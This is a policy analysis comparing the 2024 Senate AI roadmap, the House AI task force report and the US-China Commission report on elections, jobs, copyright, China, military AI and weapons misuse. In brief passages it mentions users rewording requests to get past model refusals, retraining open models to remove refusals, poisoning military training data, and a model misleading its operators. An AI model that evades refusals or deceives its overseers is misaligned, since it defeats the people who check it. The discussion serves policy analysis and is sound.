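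The roadmap has a two-paragraph section on elections. In it, the senators encouraged work on *watermarks*, signals that software hides in the content it makes, and on *provenance*, a record of where a file came from and who has changed it. They asked companies that deploy AI to have protections against "objectively false" content ready before the November vote, and pointed states to two federal toolkits. In the section on innovation, they also supported grants to help local election offices prepare for AI. These recommendations did not legally bind campaigns.

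Watermarks help least against people who set out to deceive voters. Someone who wants to fake a candidate's voice can run an open model that adds no watermark, or remove the code that adds one. Provenance records are more promising, because an honest campaign can attach them to its real recordings and invite voters to doubt anything that lacks them. However, most voters would have to look for the record, and a clip may lose it when someone films it off a screen and shares the copy.

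The First Amendment protects much false political speech, so it would have been an obstacle to a binding rule. California enacted such a rule, and a federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, about two weeks after the governor signed it. The senators knew of this difficulty and asked companies to protect free speech while acting against false content.

None of the House report's 15 chapters is about elections. A faked recording of a candidate belongs, if anywhere, in the chapter on content authenticity, but the task force's rule about demonstrable harm is hard to apply to election deepfakes. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her can show a court both the picture and the harm it did to her, whereas a candidate who loses by 400 votes after a fake recording spreads can produce the recording but cannot show how many people believed it or would have voted differently.

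Timing may also explain the missing chapter. The senators published their report six months before a presidential election, while the House report came out six weeks after it, when few people thought deepfakes had decided the result. None of the three election bills before the Senate Rules Committee that May became law.

### Job losses and skill shortages

The House task force wrote mainly about the shortage of people who can build AI, which is a different problem from workers losing their jobs to it. A country could have too few machine-learning engineers in the same year that AI puts bookkeepers out of work, and most of those bookkeepers would not become engineers.

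Participants in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's forum widely agreed that workers from "blue collar positions to C-suite executives" worried about their jobs. The group encouraged laws on retraining, with incentives for employers and for workers who go back to college. It also wanted Congress to explore the effects of general-purpose systems becoming able to replace people, and to develop a policy in response, including ways to fight disruptive job losses. The most concrete item was a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record how many jobs automation removes, how many it creates and which skills employers want.

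Better statistics are a sensible start because ordinary employment figures don't record why a job disappeared. A company that dismisses forty translators may blame AI to impress its investors when the real cause is a lost contract. Another may stop hiring junior staff, so no one loses a job and the missing vacancies go uncounted. But statistics only measure displacement after it has happened. The roadmap doesn't say how much displacement should trigger action, and it has no plan for people whose new skills also go out of date.

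The task force accepted that AI would displace some workers while changing or creating other jobs, but its recommendations focused on science teaching in schools, AI literacy, new routes into AI work and a better count of the AI workforce. For people already in work, it recommended that Congress monitor how labour laws and worker protections interact with AI. These measures could help students who want a career in AI and employers who can't fill posts, but they would do very little for displaced workers such as bookkeepers.

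The senators also wanted to admit more highly skilled immigrants, which would also address a shortage of skilled workers. But they treated job loss as a problem that might need its own policy, while the task force mostly did not.

### Copyright

This heading covers two disputes. The first is over whether a company may train a model on novels, songs or news articles without paying for them. The second is over what models produce, such as a song in the voice of a singer who never recorded it. Copyright covers the singer's recordings but not the sound of her voice, so the second dispute requires different laws.

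The senators encouraged committees to consider whether developers should disclose what is in their training data, and to review reports that the Copyright Office was preparing. They also suggested considering a law against the unauthorized use of a person's name, image, likeness or voice, with fraud victims as well as performers in mind.

The House task force recognized that generative AI posed a particular challenge to people who make a living from creative work. It was less sure that Congress should act, since authors and publishers were already suing AI companies and the courts might settle the matter. Those cases center on *fair use*, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

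Waiting for the courts has gotten some writers money without any help from Congress. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and that September the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The lawsuit didn't produce a general rule, because other judges have reasoned differently and the payment was for piracy. A novelist whose publisher sold the developer a legitimate copy would have gained nothing from the ruling.

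### The same subjects in the Commission report

The Commission came closest to these harms when it discussed Chinese censorship of AI models and the data that China collects through surveillance. It treated both as factors in competition. Censorship can slow Chinese developers, who have to stop chatbots from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre and may lose useful training text. Surveillance can help them, because street cameras supply many faces for training recognition software. This view treats people under surveillance, such as a man followed to his mosque, mainly as a source of data.

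The senators had no mandate to study China, but they sometimes wrote in the same way. They suggested a ban on AI for *social scoring*, software that rates people on their general behaviour, and contrasted American freedom with "widespread use of such a system" by the Chinese Communist Party. This overstates the reach of China's social credit system, which is a mix of local schemes and official blacklists, many of them aimed at companies and people who ignore court judgments. No single AI score covers every citizen. Social scoring was one of the few uses of AI that the senators proposed banning, though they also asked committees to review whether others should be banned or "extremely limited".

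Concern about China has also influenced privacy law. Three weeks before the roadmap came out, Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data to China and other foreign adversaries. Brokers may still be able to sell the same data, including medical histories, to American firms. The senators' comprehensive law would have covered both foreign and domestic sales.

### Complaints that the authors named harms and left them alone

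Later in May 2024, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and other groups replied to the senators with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the senators had listened too much to industry and had put off binding rules on harms people were already suffering. They wanted Congress to act on discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the power of the largest technology companies.

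The participant lists only partly support the complaint about industry. By a count of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's list, 15 of the 31 people at the inaugural forum worked for technology companies, including the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and three represented trade unions. At the workforce forum, however, five of the 15 people came from unions and four from companies. The forum on high-impact uses included both the head of the National Fair Housing Alliance and the founder of Upstart, a company that uses AI to judge loan applications. Critics of AI attended the meetings on their own subjects but had more trouble getting their proposals into the roadmap as firm requests.

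Civil rights groups responded more favorably to the House report, perhaps because the task force had stated the harms so plainly. The ACLU praised the task force for recognizing discrimination and surveillance as present harms and for focusing on "real, not speculative, harms". But it added that "more concrete action is needed" and that states should keep the power to go further than Congress. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), Maya Wiley, who had attended the senators' first forum, described faulty systems that deny people life-saving care, reject their mortgages or put them in jail for crimes they didn't commit.

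In *Lawyers' Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law likewise welcomed the task force's account of how AI use by businesses, government and the police had contributed to discrimination, and urged Congress to legislate. The group's president, Damon Hewitt, had spoken on a panel for the task force. The fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected also include one from a lawyer at the group.

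The lawmakers mostly said that agreement had to come first. The senators described their list as "not an exhaustive menu" and left the drafting to committees. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat on the task force, had already introduced bills on deepfakes and algorithmic bias. She said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Clarke (2024) that she was pleased with the findings of a bipartisan report that "wasn't geared to detail specific legislative recommendations". Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) gave a more practical reason: members disagreed over the language of particular bills, and naming them became counterproductive.

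That is a fair defence of the report, since endorsing Clarke's bills would probably have lost it some Republican signatures, but it is less convincing as a plan for legislation. Members who can't agree on a bill's wording in a report with no legal effect will find it harder to agree when companies could be fined under the bill. An incremental approach also fails if nobody follows up on the first steps.

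### What Congress has passed since

Congress did take one such step, on fake intimate images. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, a month after the roadmap. It did not become law before that Congress ended, so they reintroduced it in 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The act has two main parts. The first makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. Conditions on the offense protect, for example, images of legitimate public concern. This part covers both real photographs and AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

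Since 19 May 2026, the second part has required websites and apps that host users' material to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that don't comply. This may help a teenager whose picture is spreading through her school more than a prosecution would, since a prosecution could take a year and would leave the picture online in the meantime.

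Free speech groups objected to this second part. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but very little for removing a lawful one, so a cautious company will delete first and may never check whether the image was lawful. Someone could exploit this by filing false complaints against a news photograph or a rival's legal pornography. The act also relies on the victim to find and report the image, and a cropped copy may no longer count as identical.

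It is hard to tell how much the 2024 documents contributed. Both congressional groups had asked for action on these images, but the bill also had the support of Melania Trump and of Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her. The subject was unusually well suited to compromise because the victims were easy to identify, hardly anyone defended the conduct, and the law imposed no general duties on the companies that build AI models.

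Congress has found it much harder to legislate on the other harms. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, but the House did not immediately pass it. At the start of that year, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, a ban on deceptive election deepfakes, a general statute on AI discrimination, a law to settle the dispute over training data or a programme for workers displaced by AI. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

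In May 2025 the House also approved a ten-year halt to the enforcement of many state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The halt could have suspended state rules on hiring software or medical AI with no federal rules to replace them, nearly the opposite of what the ACLU had asked for five months earlier. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

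## China, military AI and other national security threats

All three documents have a section or chapter on national security, a phrase that covers two different dangers. One is that a rival gains a new ability or gets access to American technology. The Chinese navy, for example, might use AI to identify American ships in satellite photographs within minutes. The other is that a military AI system fails or escalates a crisis faster than people can manage. For example, an American destroyer's software might mistake a fishing boat for a missile craft, and a tired officer might trust that identification. The United States and China could then be fighting within hours, even though China had gained no new ability or technology.

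The remedies also differ. A government that fears a rival's progress can speed up its own work or keep its technology from the rival, while one that fears failures can test more, slow down or agree on limits with the rival. Some measures reduce one danger but increase the other. For example, software that fires sooner may save a ship from a real missile, but it leaves the crew less time to notice that the target is a fishing boat.

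| Document | A rival gains ability or access | A military or intelligence system fails, or speeds up a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap | Export controls, secure chips, secrecy for powerful models, monitoring of adversaries, stronger American cyber capabilities | Policy on autonomous weapons, models that leak secrets, trustworthy software for military vehicles and weapons |
| House report | Adversaries' military use of AI, faster adoption by the Pentagon | Oversight of autonomous weapons, training, international cooperation on military AI |
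| Commission report | Chips, computing power, models, data, Chinese weapons, surveillance and influence operations | Reasons for Chinese commanders to distrust AI, and part of a box on diplomacy |

Most of the Senate report's national security section, and nearly all of the commission's discussion of AI, is about China's progress. The House task force report covers the different threats more evenly.

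### Chips, computing power, models and data

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission broke AI competition into four elements: advanced chips, computing power, models and data. Its strongest evidence for an American lead concerned chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. The commission cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge processors. China was spending heavily to catch up. State-led investment since 2014 had passed $150 billion, and a fund announced in May 2024 could bring it to $197.5 billion if all the money was new.

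A Huawei executive claimed that the company's Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models, and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia had already replaced it when Huawei made the comparison. Chinese factories also have to throw away a large share of the advanced chips they make on older equipment, which raises the cost of the rest. If only one chip in three works, the price of each working chip has to cover the cost of making three.

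The commissioners added that national security probably needs only a fraction of the AI infrastructure that the commercial market needs. If that is right, export controls could leave Chinese chatbot companies short of chips while the Chinese military still has plenty. A lead in chips would then be weaker evidence of a lead in weapons than the rest of the chapter implies.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world cloud computing market, against about 8 percent for China's three largest providers. But the Commission had found cases of what it feared, Chinese companies gaining access to restricted chips through the cloud. iFlytek, a voice recognition company that Washington blacklisted in 2019, was renting time on A100 chips. A company in Australia had set up a service with Nvidia's newer H100 chips, partly to run AI for Chinese firms. "There is demand. There is profit," one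 of its executives said. American rules barred Chinese companies from buying such chips even for use abroad, but no law let the government restrict cloud access as broadly as it restricted exports.

Engineers and industry insiders estimated that American models were at least one year ahead of China's, while the chairman of Alibaba estimated at least two. By June 2024, some analysts thought that the best Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. GPT-4 was then 15 months old, which fits the lower estimate. The commissioners also cited a count in which China had 40 percent of the world's large language models and the United States had 50 percent. That comparison is much less useful, because a country can have dozens of mediocre models. The head of Baidu, a Chinese search company, complained that China had "too many" models and that they wasted computing power.

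The Commission expected China to generate 48.6 zettabytes of data in 2025 and the United States 30.6 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). These totals do not measure how useful the data is, as the Commission recognised. It gave China the advantage in quantity and in footage from public places, and the United States the advantage in quality and diversity.

Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers who worked in the United States fell from 65 to 57 percent, while the share working in China rose from less than 3 percent to 12 percent.

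Almost all these figures measure how close China is to the United States. The chapter does describe one kind of testing, in which Chinese regulators require companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a chatbot gives "safe" answers, though "safe" here is largely a political standard. The chapter does not compare how well the two countries test AI for dangerous failures.

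### What the Chinese military buys

The Commission's best numbers on Chinese military AI come from a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. CSET looked at almost 2,000 contracts that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, awarded between April and November 2020. It judged 119 of them, about 6 percent, to be directly related to AI.

Of those 119 contracts, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 16 percent for maintenance and logistics. Another 7 percent were for information and electronic warfare. Simulation and training, automatic target recognition, and command and control each accounted for 4 percent. The American military's purchases followed a similar pattern.

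The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that this was a dated sample of unclassified contracts from before ChatGPT. The most sensitive projects are also the least likely to appear in public records, so the five contracts for command and control may be a poor measure of how far China had progressed. The percentages also count contracts, which can differ enormously in size, so one command system for a whole region could matter more than twenty drones.

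The commissioners were most concerned about surveillance. AI can sort through satellite images and radio signals much faster than human analysts, which could help China find American forces quickly in a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Chinese experts also saw AI as useful for tracking an enemy's submarines and land-based nuclear forces.

Using AI to track submarines belongs under both meanings of national security. Missile submarines help prevent nuclear war because an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack, so their owner does not have to fire first. A government that thinks an enemy has used AI to find its submarines may feel it has to fire their missiles before it loses them. The Commission discussed this tracking only as a Chinese capability.

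The Commission's evidence on weapons that choose their own targets is thinner. It described the Blowfish A2, a small unmanned helicopter that carries guns and bombs and reportedly uses AI to identify ships, vehicles and people. It also described a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which Chinese soldiers displayed at a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. The robot's maker, Unitree, said that it did not sell to the military. If so, the army got one anyway, which supports the Commission's argument that China's civilian robotics industry can supply its armed forces but does not show that the robot could choose a target reliably.

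The AI part of the chapter also covers influence operations. The commissioners cited Microsoft's account of a group with links to the Chinese Communist Party that used AI-made material across 175 websites and 58 languages. Before and during Taiwan's election in January 2024, the group spread AI-made memes and a suspected fake recording in which Terry Gou, founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft called this the first use of AI to influence a foreign election.

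A fake recording like this could also appear under the senators' heading on elections. The Commission covered it because the people responsible had links to China.

### Hasty decisions and poisoned data

The fullest discussion of the danger that military AI might fail is a short passage about Chinese commanders, in which the Commission gave three reasons why they might hesitate to rely on AI for important decisions.

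The first is political, since the Communist Party keeps tight control over nuclear and cyber weapons and Xi Jinping may prefer his own judgement to a computer's. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also described support among Chinese policy experts for keeping humans "in the loop" and limiting AI in nuclear weapons systems.

The second reason is that the People's Liberation Army has little data from real wars, so a model might learn from exercises in which the enemy behaves as the planners expect. It could then give officers confident but wrong advice. The American navy has a similar problem. It has fought far more recently than China's, but it has not fought a large enemy fleet since 1945.

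The third risk is that AI could make a crisis worse. Experts in both countries recognised that using AI in military decision-making could encourage hasty choices. They also warned that each side might *poison* the other's data, which means corrupting the material an AI system learns from. For example, if an army trained software to recognise ships from photographs found online, an enemy could publish thousands of pictures of ferries with a particular stripe on the deck, then paint the same stripe on its landing ships. The software might then mistake landing ships on their way to Taiwan for ferries.

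These concerns apply to the United States as much as to China, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took some of them from American experts. But the commission used them only to explain Chinese reluctance, and did not recommend that Congress check whether American systems had the same weaknesses. The chapter's summary says AI could help both militaries "accelerate battlefield decision-making", and counts this among the ways AI might change the balance of power. It thus treats faster decisions as an advantage to compete for, although they are also a possible cause of a hasty war.

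### Safety as a subject for diplomacy

The Commission covered AI safety in a separate box about talks with Beijing. China attended the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and agreed with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries to share an approach to identifying and reducing AI risks. That month, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. China supported an American-led resolution on AI at the United Nations in March 2024, and American and Chinese officials met privately in Geneva that May.

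The Commission thought this engagement superficial because China had made few promises about military AI. China did not support the American-led declaration on responsible military use in November 2023. In a 2021 position paper, it had asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI but left room for "legitimate national defense capabilities". The Commission pointed out that Beijing might use that phrase to cover an invasion of Taiwan.

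This was a fair test of China's willingness to accept limits, but it left out what the two sides might usefully agree on. Governments that distrust each other can still share an interest in avoiding war. They could agree to warn each other when a drone strays, or to keep AI out of particular decisions.

The Commission noted in the box that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American call in May 2024 for a commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons. On 16 November, three days before the Commission published its report, Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Their statement included no system of inspection, and a government could keep the promise while giving its leader only five minutes to act on an AI-generated warning. Still, the statement was more than the Commission had led readers to expect from Beijing.

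### The Pentagon in the House report

The House task force agreed with the Commission that adversaries were adopting AI for military use. It also thought AI had become critical to American security and could greatly improve the Pentagon's ordinary business, such as ordering spare parts, where a mistake might leave a truck off the road for a week.

Its members paid more attention than the commissioners did to how the American military would use AI. They wanted Congress to support more AI training for defence staff, keep overseeing policy on autonomous weapons, and back international cooperation on military AI. The training matters because an officer who knows how a target recognition system goes wrong is better placed to overrule it.

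American policy does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. If an operator doesn't have time to approve each shot at a volley of incoming missiles, people have to exercise that judgment earlier, when they decide where to put the defensive system, what it may shoot at and when to turn it on.

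Soldiers have already trusted older automated systems that were wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the classification. Although the Patriot did not use modern AI, these deaths meet the task force's standard of demonstrable harm.

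Congressional committees can ask for test results and question generals, but their oversight is limited because they usually learn about a secret weapon late and from the department that wants to buy it. The task force did not say how reliable Congress should require such a weapon to be before it goes into service.

### Export controls and secrecy in the Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's national security section covers China and autonomous weapons, but also space debris, security clearances, fentanyl and the electricity that data centres use. The group put a long list of defence spending under its innovation heading, from supercomputers for the Pentagon to a system for sharing data among all the armed services.

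Some of these proposals address failures of AI systems. The group supported money for "secure and trustworthy algorithms" in autonomous military platforms. It also asked committees to consider whether to write parts of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy into law, or to require notice when the Pentagon develops or deploys such weapons. Congress later took the milder option in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

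The senators also wanted intelligence and defence agencies to work with AI companies to keep models from inadvertently leaking or reconstructing classified information. Reconstruction is harder to prevent because a model could do it without ever having seen a secret document. For example, it might combine a shipping notice, a job advertisement and a satellite photograph to work out where the navy is building something. Each item is public, so removing classified documents from the training data would not prevent this.

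Most of the section, however, is about technology that adversaries might obtain. The senators asked for a framework to decide "when, or if" the government should place export controls on powerful AI systems. They also asked committees to look into security mechanisms on advanced chips. Such a mechanism might, for instance, let a chip confirm which country it is in and, if well designed, would be harder for smugglers to alter than a shipping label.

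In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule roughly like the one the senators had in mind. It controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exempted open models. The department based the threshold on computation, although the senators had preferred capability. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, too soon to tell how well this threshold worked.

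The senators wanted better software and enough staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. In 2025, the Commission went further and urged Congress to consider merging the bureau with the Treasury's sanctions office and other bodies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. A single agency might catch a company that slips between two sets of rules, but officials could also spend years working out who reports to whom.

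The senators asked when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and suggested the Energy Department's treatment of *Restricted Data* as a model. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it without government help.

If this were applied to AI, a company might spend a billion dollars training a model for hospitals and banks, then learn that the model was a state secret. Engineers without security clearances, including many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on, would have to stop working on it, and the customers would not receive it. A company that expected this might avoid tests that could reveal a dangerous ability.

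Secrecy is useful when a single copy could do great harm, because nobody can recall a stolen file. But the senators' question covers only what happens if an adversary acquires the system. A model that misleads its own operators is dangerous even if nobody steals it, and classifying it would exclude many of the independent researchers who might discover the problem.

### Whether falling behind is the main danger

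All three groups wanted the United States to lead, and the Commission based its whole argument on that aim. Its commissioners thought that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whoever develops them first, and that the winner would "tip the balance of power in its favor". Their call for a race to AGI follows from this premise.

The argument is strong in the case of Taiwan. If China could find and hit American ships much faster than they could defend themselves, its leaders might expect to win a short war with few losses. A strong American position could deter them from starting one. On this view, staying ahead helps prevent war, and delay can also lead to deaths.

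But racing can create its own dangers. Suppose two countries each have a new targeting system, and a year of testing would cut each system's chance of a disastrous failure from 10 percent to 2 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4 percent if both countries test and 19 percent if both skip the tests, and neither gains a lead when both skip. Each may still skip them, because a country that tests alone will spend a year behind its rival.

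The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that an untested weapon is worth having. Commanders often dislike weapons that malfunction, because their own troops are closest to those weapons. The Chinese doubts that the Commission described suggest that this concern still matters. They also weaken the case for hurrying, because the United States has less reason to be first to hand important military decisions to AI if Chinese leaders are reluctant to do so.

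Governments also misjudge how far ahead their rivals are. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". By September 1961 the estimate was 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but fear of a gap had helped speed up the arms race, and the country went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

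Falling behind is still dangerous, because a country that is losing may feel it has no time for testing, while one with a comfortable lead can give up some of that lead to test. The Commission could have used this point to reconcile its aim with caution, by asking Congress to make testing a condition of the funding it wanted, but in its AI recommendations it asked for speed and scale.

The commissioners kept this premise in their 2025 report. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quoted them as saying that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will "control the encryption of the digital economy". This claim is too strong, because other countries can adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and the first American standards for it came out in August 2024. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations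 for US Congress* reports that another of the Commission's main recommendations that year, on the technology race with China, is in a classified annex. The public therefore cannot tell whether it contains any precautions.

### A different race

Ngor Luong, a member of the Commission's staff who testified to it in 2024 as an analyst at CSET, has since questioned which race the United States should worry about. Luong (2026) argued in *Two Loops* that China was competing mainly by spreading AI widely, while American companies concentrated on building the most powerful models.

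The first of the two loops works through open models. When Alibaba publishes one of its Qwen models, developers around the world adapt it, and other laboratories can build on what they learn. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had more than 100,000 such adaptations. Low prices help too. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a combined index of tests, cost $4.81.

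The second loop is in factories. A manufacturer uses a small model to inspect its products, and production-line cameras record new data that improves the model. Luong gave the example of a factory in Guangdong that cut equipment repairs by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. That sum is modest, so the argument depends on similar gains in thousands of factories and on data from one factory being useful to others.

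American export controls target the largest training runs, where the United States remains far ahead. xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. But a factory's inspection model can run on ordinary hardware. If small models matter most in industry, the controls may protect the US lead in the wrong kind of model.

The paper also contains evidence that weakens its warnings. In August 2025, American models received 93 percent of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models. Microsoft estimated that 28.3 percent of Americans used AI in the second half of that year, compared with 16.3 percent of people in China. A prominent Chinese developer described the country's good data as "fragmented and scattered". The 93 percent figure probably overstates the American lead, because website visits don't include use by companies that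 download an open model and run it themselves, as a factory might well do.

In Luong's account, a country can have the best model in the world and still fall behind because it is slow to use AI in its ports and factories. Skipping a few months of safety tests on the next large model would do little to help it catch up there. But Luong kept the U.S.-China Commission's main concern, since the paper's suggestions for Congress are mostly about how the United States can compete better. In *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack*, which the Commission published in June 2026, its chair, Randy Schriver, likewise described competition with China as the source of "real stakes for our security and our economy".

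The second loop may also have military consequences. A drone that recognises trucks can use much the same kind of small vision model as a camera that recognises faulty parts, and neither needs large numbers of Nvidia's best chips. This is consistent with the Commission's statement in 2024 that military AI needs only a fraction of the computing power that commercial AI does. Controls on advanced chips could slow China's largest models considerably but have little effect on its drones.

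## Weapons misuse, cyberattack and open models

An AI model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is a national security threat and, if the weapon works, could also cause a catastrophe. None of the three documents has a chapter on this danger. The roadmap, written by four senators, spreads it over several headings, the House task force report covers it in the chapter on open and closed systems, and the Commission's report mostly leaves it out. A month before the roadmap came out, four other senators, including the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, had sent those four a short framework that dealt only with this danger.

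| Subject | Senate roadmap | House report | Commission report | Romney framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Defence money under innovation; biological weapons under National Security | Open and closed systems | No recommendation on AI's part in them | Biological, chemical and nuclear risks |
| Cyberattack | American cyber capabilities; sharing of warnings | Mainly the security of federal systems | Chinese operations | One of its four risks |
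| Open models | A study of release choices | "Limited evidence" for restrictions; monitoring | Mainly whether they help Chinese developers | A licence would set how widely a developer could share a model |
| Testing before release | Voluntary for now; committees to work out when to require it | Work on standards and evaluation | No recommendation | Compulsory for the largest models |

### Weapons in the three documents

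The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed most of its proposed funding for CBRN defence under military spending. The list includes tools for evaluating models at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. A single item supports both advances in "AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis" and safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens. Combining the two makes some sense because chemists use the same methods to make medicines and poisons. But an agency with one budget for both could spend nearly all of it on the advances.

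Under National Security, the senators wrote that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons. They referred committees to the work of two earlier commissions, particularly on stopping adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-enhanced weapons programme. Such controls work better against a government laboratory that orders a lot of specialised equipment than against a few people using a chatbot and a makeshift workspace.

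Under "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, which leaves the industry to decide how strict those standards are. They also wanted committees to support *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, along with auditing standards and rewards for outsiders who report faults. On open models, they asked only for an investigation of the differences between ways of releasing a model.

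The House task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and it found limited evidence for restricting them. It wanted the government to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and keep monitoring the risks of open models. Openness affects the risk of weapons misuse because the developer of a closed model can make it refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do none of this, and a user with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing.

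But closed models can be dangerous too. Users often get around refusals by rewording their requests, and thieves may steal the model. Lawmakers who treat weapons misuse as a problem of open models may ask too little of the companies whose closed models are the most capable.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules for advanced AI, complained that the task force had used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. It also argued that the discussion of CBRN weapons assumed that AI would never be able to coach terrorists effectively. That goes too far, because the task force called for evaluating the threat, which would be unnecessary if it were sure the threat would never exist. A better complaint is that the task force named no test result that would justify a restriction. If an agency found that an open model gave real help with a weapon, the task force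 asked only that it report this to Congress.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission must report on China's part in spreading weapons of mass destruction, so AI help for foreign weapons makers was within its mandate. Its biotechnology recommendations, however, address ownership and access. For example, it recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services approve and oversee Chinese involvement in companies that operate in the United States and do genomic research or develop drugs. The Commission mainly considered whether open models help Chinese developers, who can download American models as easily as anyone else. Misuse of those models by an American group, such as a cult, was outside its mandate.

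### The Romney framework

Romney wrote the framework with Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. They sent it to the senators who wrote the roadmap on 16 April 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, describes it as the first congressional framework to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. The framework covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It does not address discrimination, job losses, elections or any other risks.

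The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets two conditions for a model to count as a "frontier model". Its training must take more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must be either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Reed's office described such models as "still yet to be developed", so the rules would have placed no burden on companies at first.

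Federal oversight would begin before training. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would check who their customers were and report big purchases. A developer would notify the government before starting to train a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. The developer would also need a licence before releasing the model. The government could license a low-risk model for open release and limit a riskier one to customers the developer had vetted.

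The senators did not settle who would run this oversight. They suggested the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or an interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Commerce already had the standards institute and the export control office, and Energy had experience handling nuclear secrets.

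Because this rule is based on size, it would miss small specialised models, such as those for biology, which usually take far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The senators took their threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but did not adopt the order's lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap on 15 May, two days before the deadline for public comments on the framework from Romney's group. The roadmap covers some of the framework's concerns, such as CBRN threats, security standards for developers and evaluation before release. The working group did not take up the framework's proposals for a licence, notice before training or duties on cloud companies. It also preferred to decide which models to cover by their capabilities rather than by computation.

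The need for bipartisan agreement does not fully explain why the roadmap proposed less. Romney's group was also bipartisan, and it agreed on a licence. Its narrow subject probably helped. Two Republicans who would not have signed a passage on disparate impact could accept federal control of a product that might help someone make a nuclear weapon.

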